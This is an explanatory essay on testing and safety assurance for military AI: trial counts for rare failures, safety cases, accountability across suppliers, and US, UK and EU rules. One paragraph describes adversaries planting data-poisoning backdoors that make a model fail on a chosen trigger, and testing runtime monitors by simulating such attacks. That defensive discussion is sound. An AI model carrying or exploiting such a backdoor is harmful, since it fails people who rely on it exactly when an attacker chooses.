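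The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests. It lists what tests of a model on its own "may include", but it requires testers to evaluate the model together with the other components, the human-machine team and the whole system. Testers also need data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those in the training data. They must consider whether the model changes when engineers compress it to fit different hardware, which matters if the developer tested the classifier in a data centre and the base runs it on a small computer beside the radar.

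As issued, the manual does not apply to generative AI, because the test procedures were not mature enough. A year earlier, Alexander had warned in a briefing for the Pentagon's operational test office that the armed forces might field AI before testers could define adequate tests. This seems to have happened with language models. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the Department of Defense's guidebook for tests during development, recommends examining human-machine teaming and *calibrated trust* (trust that matches how reliable the system is) early enough to avoid costly rework.

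Safeguards need tests of their own. An enemy who can tamper with training data may plant a *backdoor*, which makes a model fail only when a chosen trigger, such as a painted mark, is present. The National Academies committee considers it impossible in practice to test for every trigger. It suggests that testers simulate such an attack to make the model fail, then check that the runtime monitor detects the failure. Testers at the base could do something similar by feeding in wrong labels and seeing who or what catches them.

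### Why rare failures need so many trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, statisticians usually set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it makes fewer than one wrongful engagement in 10,000 decisions, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

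The Pentagon wants to field new commercial models within 30 days of their release. If testers can't reuse any evidence from the previous model, they would have to run 30,000 trials in that time, or 1,000 a day, without a single failure. Testing offices have lost staff, and this pace would be remarkable even without those losses.

Showing that a system is unsafe takes far fewer trials than showing that it is safe. With one classifier and the operator's check, the hypothetical base fires at about one harmless object a day, so testers would probably see this within three days.

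The 3/n rule also requires the trials to be independent and representative. If 30,000 video frames come from 100 drone flights, the frames within each flight are so alike that testers may have little more than 100 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be close to 3%, not 0.01%.

The base sees 1,000 tracks a day, so it could run a new classifier in *shadow mode* for a month, labelling real tracks while controlling nothing, and collect 30,000 decisions. But most of those tracks would be birds. At 1,000 crewed flights a year, only about 82 would be crewed aircraft. Even if the classifier flagged none of them, testers could conclude only that it flags fewer than about 3.6% of crewed aircraft. The base's safety requirement was a rate of no more than 0.2%, or 0.01% if the other safeguards fail together. Testers would need a year and a half of flights to support the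 0.2% limit and 30 years to support the 0.01% limit.

### Two arguments against statistical proof

Two papers from 1993 explain why this problem gets much worse for the most dangerous systems. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, considered software that controls aircraft, where engineers often want less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so 1,000 copies running day and night would need more than a century to complete that much testing. Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. The first, projecting how the failure rate will fall as programmers fix faults, still takes too much testing when the target rate is so low. The second, combining several versions of a program, doesn't solve the problem because nobody can confirm by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had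 already given reason to doubt that versions fail independently.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, at City University in London, approached the question through what a person should believe after a run of successes. If someone starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely, and then sees n clean trials, the probability that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After a run of decisions without failure, the chance of at least one failure in an equally long run is about one half. A system that made 30,000 decisions in a month without failing would therefore have a roughly even chance of failing at least once in the next 30,000. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers have evidence besides tests, such as a careful development process, but thought it was rarely strong enough to justify claims of extreme reliability.

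That conclusion applies less strongly to many defence systems, because their target is often much less strict than one failure in a billion hours. Testing can demonstrate a rate of one failure in 10,000 decisions. This is difficult at the base because testers must demonstrate such a rate for a rare kind of object, and do so again after each update.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Simulation is the most obvious alternative to real trials. A computer can run 30,000 simulated raids overnight, but the result limits the failure rate only in the simulator. Testers have to add an allowance for cases in which the real system would fail and the simulated one would not. Showing that such cases occur less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 real trials, as many as testers would need without the simulator. Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out, because even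 a crude simulator can reveal a failure that testers can then reproduce at the base.

Prior evidence can substantially reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose engineers have good grounds to be 90% confident that the system practically never makes a certain mistake, and think that otherwise it makes the mistake at least once in 10,000 decisions. They would then reach 95% confidence after about 7,500 clean trials. Whether the initial 90% still holds after the model is replaced depends on the evidence behind it. Confidence based on the old model's record mostly disappears, while confidence based on a proof about the runtime monitor remains, because the monitor has not changed. Integrators therefore have a practical reason to base as much of the safety argument as possible on parts they rarely update.

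Some evidence about the old model can survive too. In any set of cases,

share the new version gets wrong ≤ share the old version gets wrong + share on which they differ.

Engineers could run the old and new versions of the classifier on a year of recordings containing 365,000 tracks. If the labels differ on 1% of them, people can examine those 3,650 tracks instead of all 365,000. This works well if the old version had a good record in the same conditions. The comparison does not test the operators, who may have learned to expect the old version's mistakes, or cover attacks unlike any in the recordings.

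A base can also release a new version in stages. The version might begin in shadow mode, then sound alarms for the operator, and only later be allowed to launch interceptors in a raid. Each stage provides evidence while mistakes do less harm than they would in the next. But operators may check less carefully once they get used to the alarms, so good results from an early stage don't fully apply to later ones. Releasing a version to 30 similar bases would produce 30,000 decisions in a day, but any fault would then affect all 30 bases.

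Monitoring continues the test after release, under real attacks that no trial can fully reproduce. However, it reveals some failures only after they have killed someone. The base can get earlier warning by recording mistakes that a safeguard caught, such as the 19 or so false alarms the operator rejects each day. A change in these false alarms can show within days that the model or its surroundings have changed.

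### A safety case for the base

None of these methods is enough alone, so the integrator has to explain how their results fit together. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that, beyond testing a system, people need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties they require. A safety case sets this out as claims, arguments and evidence. In the definitions Lee and colleagues use, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

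In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a similar document for the Pentagon, where several of them work. Their *assurance case* has to show that a system will achieve its purpose as well as avoid unacceptable risks. They want a single case because a system can pass several separate reviews and still be dangerous as a whole, just as it can be dangerous when each of its components is safe. For example, a cybersecurity team might look for the usual software weaknesses in a robot while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both could pass the robot without anyone checking whether a doctored camera image could make it swerve into someone.

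The table below sketches part of a safety case for the counter-drone system, with invented evidence. The main claim is that in daylight the base will fire at a crewed aircraft no more than once in 1,000 years.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1,000 crewed flights a year pass near the base | Air traffic records | Traffic may rise in a war |
| The classifier flags at most 0.2% of them as hostile | No errors on 1,500 recorded flights | The recordings may lack some aircraft or weather |
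| The operator misses at most 5% of these false alarms | No misses in 60 staged alarms | Crews may be more alert in a trial |
| The launch software fails to block at most 1% of the shots | No failures in 300 trials | Position data may arrive late in a raid |
| These safeguards fail independently (weakest link) | A review of the design documents | The operator and the launch software may use the same flight schedule |

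The argument that connects them is a multiplication:

1,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001 wrongful shots a year.

Each of the three test results gives a limit with 95% confidence, so the confidence that all three limits hold could be as low as 85%. The assumption that the operator and the launch software fail independently is a worse problem, because only a paper review supports it. If the operator misses every helicopter that the software misses, the base will fire at a crewed aircraft about once in 50 years. Testing the two safeguards together would take about 6,000 staged false alarms. It would be cheaper to give the software another source of information, such as the signals aircraft send to identify themselves, and to check that nothing else could make both safeguards fail together.

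This part of the safety case isn't enough on its own, because a system that never fires would satisfy it. The integrator also needs claims about hostile drones that get through and interceptors that fall on people. A hazard analysis such as STPA identifies the hazards that these claims need to cover.

### How a model's case fits into the system's case

Researchers at the University of York have published two guides that divide the work this way. AMLAS (*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, 2021) covers the learned component. Its six stages are defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. SACE (*Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments*, 2022) covers the whole autonomous system. It starts with the operating context and potentially hazardous scenarios, then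 moves on to requirements, design and managing failures. It also addresses what happens if the system leaves the conditions its designers intended.

In the base's safety case, the SACE part would produce the requirement that the classifier flag at most 0.2% of crewed aircraft. The developer would then use AMLAS to argue that the classifier meets this requirement, by showing that the training images include enough helicopters, that the model passes tests on data kept separate from training, and that the result still holds when the classifier receives images from the base's own camera. This argument supports the second row of the table.

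If a reviewer then discovers that the operator and the launch software do share a flight schedule, the limit falls to 0.01%. The developer's argument is still sound but no longer sufficient. A developer working without the system argument could not know this.

The division suits a classifier better than a language model, because AMLAS requires the integrator to specify exactly what the component must do. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover many capabilities of modern models only after training, and often have no agreed right answers to test against. Safety cases for such models therefore tend to rely on comparison. For example, an integrator might claim that a model's reports contain serious errors no more often than officers' reports did. This claim can be reasonable, but it provides little assurance if nobody ever checked the officers' reports.

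### When a safety case persuades only its authors

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that it had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open".

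This is an extreme example of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage it, because engineers told to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to say so. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe. Her criticism is strongest when engineers write the case after the design is finished and a customer is waiting. The 30-day target creates much the same conditions.

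Kapusta and colleagues' approach carries a related risk. They assume that developers can rearrange existing safety, cybersecurity and ethics documents into an assurance case, which would save time by avoiding repeated tests. But documents written for separate reviews may still have the same gaps between them, so someone has to look for what none of them covers.

Bloomfield and Rushby's preferred method, Assurance 2.0, counters the bias by having people search for *defeaters*, or reasons a claim might be false. Whoever writes the case must answer each defeater or openly accept the remaining doubt. One defeater for the weakest link at the base would be "the flight schedule stops updating during a raid". Haddon-Cave wanted shorter, more readable documents called "risk cases". Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each case, and that a registry keep the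 approved versions so auditors can trace what changed.

All of these are plausible, though there is little direct evidence that any of them prevents accidents. Outside reviewers probably help most if they have time to run their own tests, since a reviewer who sees only the authors' documents may inherit the authors' assumptions. It would also help if the integrator wrote down, before testing, which results would lead it to reject the system, because people find it much easier to explain away a bad result when they haven't committed to such criteria.

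### What should reopen the case

Kapusta and colleagues recommend rechecking a fielded system at regular intervals and after particular events, and making its approval depend on those checks. A good safety case shortens this work because it lets the integrator trace which claims a change affects.

| What changes | Invented example | What to examine again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer supplies a new version or compresses the old one | Error rates, and how many of the new errors operators catch |
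| Prompt | Someone tells the report-writing model to be brief, and it starts leaving out "unconfirmed" | Reports on difficult cases, and what officers conclude from them |
| Data source | The camera gets new software, or the flight schedule moves to another server | The classifier's error rates and the independence of the safeguards |
| Staffing | One operator covers the night shift instead of two | How many false alarms the operator catches, and how quickly |
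| Mission | The base starts to receive wounded soldiers, and crewed flights rise to 4,000 a year | The classifier's limit, which falls from 0.2% to 0.05% |

The staffing and mission changes are probably the easiest to miss, because the software stays the same and nobody may think to tell the integrator. When the commander adds the flights, the classifier's existing test results become inadequate, because supporting the new limit would take 6,000 clean flights instead of 1,500.

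If an outside supplier maintains the model, the contract should require notice of any change or let the integrator keep a fixed copy. Without either, the integrator could ask the model the same questions every day and investigate when the answers change. Even an unchanged language model often varies its wording, so the integrator has to compare the facts and recommendations in the answers.

Unexpected failures should reopen the safety case even if nothing seems to have changed. If the base is meant to fire at a harmless object no more than once in 10,000 decisions, that limit allows about one such shot every ten days. Four or more in ten days would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the fourth is a sensible trigger for reopening the case, but a single shot at a helicopter must be enough.

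While the case is reopened, the commander could leave the system on but return it to the last stage of release for which the evidence still holds, for instance by keeping the alarms but forbidding automatic launches. Without automatic launches, a raid with 113 alarms an hour takes more than one operator, so the base must have extra operators trained and available before anyone installs the update.

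## Who answers for the safety of the whole

Reopening a safety case, refusing an update and paying for extra operators all require authority over more than one part of a system, but different organisations usually control the parts. The invented base depends on six parties, and they may all have done their jobs in the earlier case where the display hides a medical helicopter.

| Party | Duty | What it did |
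|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supply a classifier that meets its specification | Its classifier labelled the drone and the helicopter correctly |
| Integrator | Join the parts as the contract requires | Its display hid harmless tracks, as the base had asked |
| Data owner | Keep the flight schedule accurate | Listed the helicopter |
| Operator | Follow the firing procedure | Fired at a real attack drone |
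| Commander | Set the rules for firing | Allowed firing only during raids |
| Approving authority | Check the system against the required standards | Found the security and test reports in order |

The loss came from a display setting, a flight path and a seeker that locks on to the larger object, and nobody was responsible for considering these together. The designers of the Atlas missile faced the same problem in the 1950s.

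Anyone responsible for the safety of the whole system would need information from every supplier and the power to change any part or stop the system. Each party at the base has only some of that information and power. The commander can forbid firing but cannot inspect the model. The integrator understands how the parts connect but does not control the base's staffing, and its contract may end at delivery. The approving authority can refuse approval but may review the system only once.

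For conventional weapons, the US armed forces' standard MIL-STD-882E requires a named official to accept each remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it, with more senior officials accepting greater risks. This works when a single programme contains the whole system. It is less clear who would accept the risks of an AI tool that a few soldiers build in the field, or of a targeting process that uses data from many separate owners.

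Whoever signs off on the system may also lack information about the models in it. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon memo of 20 October, which notes that what a contractor can disclose about a language model depends on the contractor's place in the supply chain. Contractors closer to the original developer generally know more. The memo is about political neutrality in models, but the same difficulty applies to safety. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Air Force told auditors its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

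### The American rules

The most important recent document is the AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It requires the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification as possible "blockers" and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could presumably waive the Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI, which is not a statute, but it could not waive the law that requires operational tests of major weapons before full production.

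The strategy gives each of its seven leading projects a "single accountable leader" but does not explicitly make that leader responsible for the safety of the whole system. The measures it prescribes are speed of deployment, use and effect on the mission, and the word "safety" does not appear in its six pages. The strategy also requires designs that let another company replace a component without the original contractor's help. Well-documented interfaces would prevent some of the failures described earlier, but the original contractor may be the only one who knows why the tracker ignores scores below 0.90.

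The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, went to 15 senior officials. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists its four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance includes ensuring AI is reliable and controllable, which is close to what an owner of the whole system would do. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum names no office to do this and directs no money to it.

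Commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible at every level of command", according to a summary of the rules by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government. This is reasonable, because an officer who orders a strike should not be able to blame the software. But commanders can also be held responsible for losses they had no means of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a machine they barely controlled. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 may be an example.

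DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, comes closer to covering a whole system. The version of January 2023 requires realistic tests against an adaptive opponent, displays that operators can understand, and new tests after significant changes. Most weapons that can select and engage targets on their own also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Two gaps matter here:

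- The senior review has an exception for supervised systems that defend installations against sudden or massed attacks. The invented base could probably use it for automatic firing.
- The directive is about weapons. A decision-support system such as Maven, whose targets a person approves, would not normally go through the senior review, even if its output leads to thousands of strikes.

The directive may change. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), published in June, the law firm Crowell & Moring expected an update soon and thought it could radically change the American approach. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision of military doctrine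 approved in April describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The revision calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Congress has mostly added reviews and reports. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. It also sets up a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models. These assessments should give integrators better evidence about components, but they do not make anyone responsible for what a model is connected to.

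*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a more practical rule, a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires each military service or agency to determine the risks of every AI-enabled capability for its particular use, check that the remedies are sufficient before deployment, and keep monitoring performance. Developers stay "fully accountable" for code that AI writes. A careful service could use the instruction to appoint an owner for a combined system. But if two services each assess their own half of a targeting process, both can comply without anyone assessing the connection between the halves.

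For drones, two new organisations might eventually answer for the safety of the whole system. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has created a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems and also wants an Autonomous Warfare Command, which still needs legislation. The command's approved mission, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is to integrate the armed forces and industry to build affordable unmanned systems quickly, but it does not mention safety.

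### Britain and the European Union

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024. It requires the main defence organisations to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how the organisation applies the ministry's AI principles. These officers now report on their progress in the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), and the ministry has had an outside ethics panel to challenge it since 2021. A named officer is an improvement on a general duty, but that officer covers all the AI in one organisation, and a combined system may span several.

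An older British practice fits the problem better. After the Nimrod disaster, the armed forces made named senior officers, called *duty holders*, personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. A duty holder can stop the flying if the risk is too high, so the person responsible for the risk also has the power to reduce it. The practice has since spread to other hazardous military activities. However, it is mainly meant to protect the forces' own people and the public, and a duty holder for a counter-drone system would still depend on AI suppliers for information.

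The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. The exclusion depends on the use, so a chatbot sold to both an army and a hospital is exempt only when the army uses it. The act classes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as "high-risk". A European military base could therefore draw power from a grid whose AI is regulated under the act, while the AI in its air defences is exempt.

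Under the act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary one so that it becomes high-risk, takes over the provider's legal duties. These duties cover the AI system rather than the larger system around it, and they don't apply to defence integrators because of the act's military exclusion.

### What the auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which Congress's auditors published on 14 October 2026, describes how the Pentagon divides the work. The CDAO issues guidance on "Responsible AI", the department's term for making AI safe and trustworthy, and the military services and agencies carry it out. A 2022 plan assigned 64 lines of effort to different offices. According to Military Times, 29 of the 64 were still incomplete in April 2026, and the CDAO had filled only three of its ten Responsible AI posts by February. The council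 that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter.

GAO also surveyed ten services and agencies about one AI project each.

| Question | Answers from ten projects |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Did any of the project's requirements match the Pentagon's Responsible AI principles? | Four said none did |
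| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

The four who had found no operational risks are perhaps more worrying than the six who had, since it is hard to believe that a military AI project has none. The three who did not know about monitoring are a problem for any safety case, because somebody has to notice when the system changes. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey dates from the summer of 2025 and that GAO does not consider the sample representative. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February, and officials thought the true number was higher. The review's director, Alissa Czyz, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that some of the ten were at an early stage. She also notes that the principles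 come from a memo, which does not have the force of a department instruction.

Confusion about roles predates the current strategy. An earlier DoD Inspector General evaluation found that the CDAO's responsibilities were "not clearly defined" because two founding documents were still drafts in June 2024. In May 2025 Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, told a hearing that the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". GAO now wants Congress to consider requiring the Pentagon to specify which organisation handles which AI duties, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The Pentagon accepted the two recommendations GAO made to it directly, to create a charter for the council and to address staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

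According to the report, since August 2025 the CDAO, which oversees Responsible AI, has answered to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The January strategy put the same under secretary in charge of setting up the Barrier Removal Board. One official therefore supervises both the office that asks for safeguards and the board that can waive them. This could make disputes quicker to settle, but it removes some of the independence the office might need to object.

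### Fewer testers, more to test

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, in 1983 so that someone outside the weapons programmes would report on whether the weapons worked. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 people, roughly half its previous staff, and to end its contractor support. He argued in his memo that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services have their own test agencies, but these belong to the organisations that buy and use the weapons.

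In December 2025 GAO reported that the Pentagon's test policies did not fully follow good practice, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. GAO made 13 recommendations, partly to get weapons to troops sooner, so it evidently did not see testing and speed as opposed (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). The strategy's 30-day target followed a month later. In May 2026 the Pentagon let more AI suppliers onto its most classified networks but, according to Kane and Chaudhry, did not expand its evaluation capacity to match.

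Nothing published links a particular accident to these cuts. Such a link would be hard to find, because a test nobody ran leaves no record of what it would have shown.

### Speed against prior assurance

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that delay also harms people. The strategy argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and that the Pentagon should give operators AI, collect their feedback within days and improve the AI faster than an enemy can adapt. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he describes obstacles in testing and contracting as operational risks. Counter-drone defence is probably his best example. Soldiers at a base under attack can't wait years for a weapon to be approved, and Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*,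 reports on a memo meant to shorten the Pentagon's historically lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new classifier would miss 2% of the base's ten daily attackers instead of 5%, and that a full test takes 60 days. If the new version works, waiting for the test means 0.3 × 60 = 18 more missed drones. But there is a 10% chance that it has a fault, which the test would find, that makes it miss half of all attackers, or 4.5 a day more than the old version. Installing it at once then saves

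0.9 × 18 = 16.2

drones on average, and costs 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 for every day that the fault goes unnoticed. Speed is the better choice if the crew would notice within 36 days. With five attackers a day getting past the classifier, they would surely notice much sooner.

A wrong entry in a target database produces no sign of trouble until somebody acts on it, and the record of the school at Minab had probably been wrong for about a decade. Learning from use is a reasonable plan for faults that appear often and do little harm each time, but a terrible one for a fault that is first discovered through a missile strike.

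The AI Now Institute takes the strongest position on prior assurance. It argues that evaluators can assess a military AI system only for a specific use in a specific setting, and that corporate and military secrecy prevents outsiders from doing so. Since it sees no evidence that these systems can meet the standards of safety-critical engineering, it supports a moratorium on military AI until such evidence exists. The point about specific uses and settings is sound, and a safety case rests on the same idea. The moratorium is harder to defend, because it would cover the classifier that protects a base as well as software that selects people to kill, and it does not account for what soldiers would lose in the meantime.

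Others defend assurance as a route to speed. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows operators what a system can and can't do. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators will learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and will work around it. They approve of the Pentagon's removal of old barriers but think it was only half the job. They also note that the department missed its own July deadline to demonstrate the strategy's first projects. The deadline may have been unrealistic, but waiving requirements evidently did not guarantee quick results.

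### Can a supplier's limits make a system safe?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised another possibility, that the model's developer could act as a safeguard. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, partly because it considered current models too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, and labelled the company a supply chain risk. The January strategy had already required officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic went to court, and on 13 October asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge, according to Bot Mutiny.

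Anthropic's limits could prevent some disasters. If the developer knows that a model is too unreliable to fire a weapon unsupervised, a contract that forbids this use adds a check that doesn't depend on the Pentagon's own reviewers. A contract that allows "any lawful use" removes that check, and legality doesn't replace it, because letting a model fire at drones in fog may be lawful but still unwise.

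But such limits would not have prevented the strike at Minab, because by Anthropic's own account they did not rule out this kind of use. A supplier also can't enforce limits on uses it can't see. Even Palantir, which knew far more about the system than Anthropic did, denies responsibility for the data. And if a base replaces Claude with another company's model, the contract's limits may no longer apply, even though the hazards of automatic firing remain.

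Enforcing a limit can even create a hazard, for instance if a supplier switches off a model during a raid. According to Carahsoft's summary, NSPM-11 requires a guarantee that no supplier can disable or modify a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible for a weapon in use, and it also protects against unannounced updates that can make a safety case out of date. However, a developer that discovers a dangerous fault must then persuade the government to act. The government therefore needs an official who can receive the warning, judge what it means for each system that contains the model, and order a change. Without one, the warning could go to a contracting office that does not know which bases use the model.
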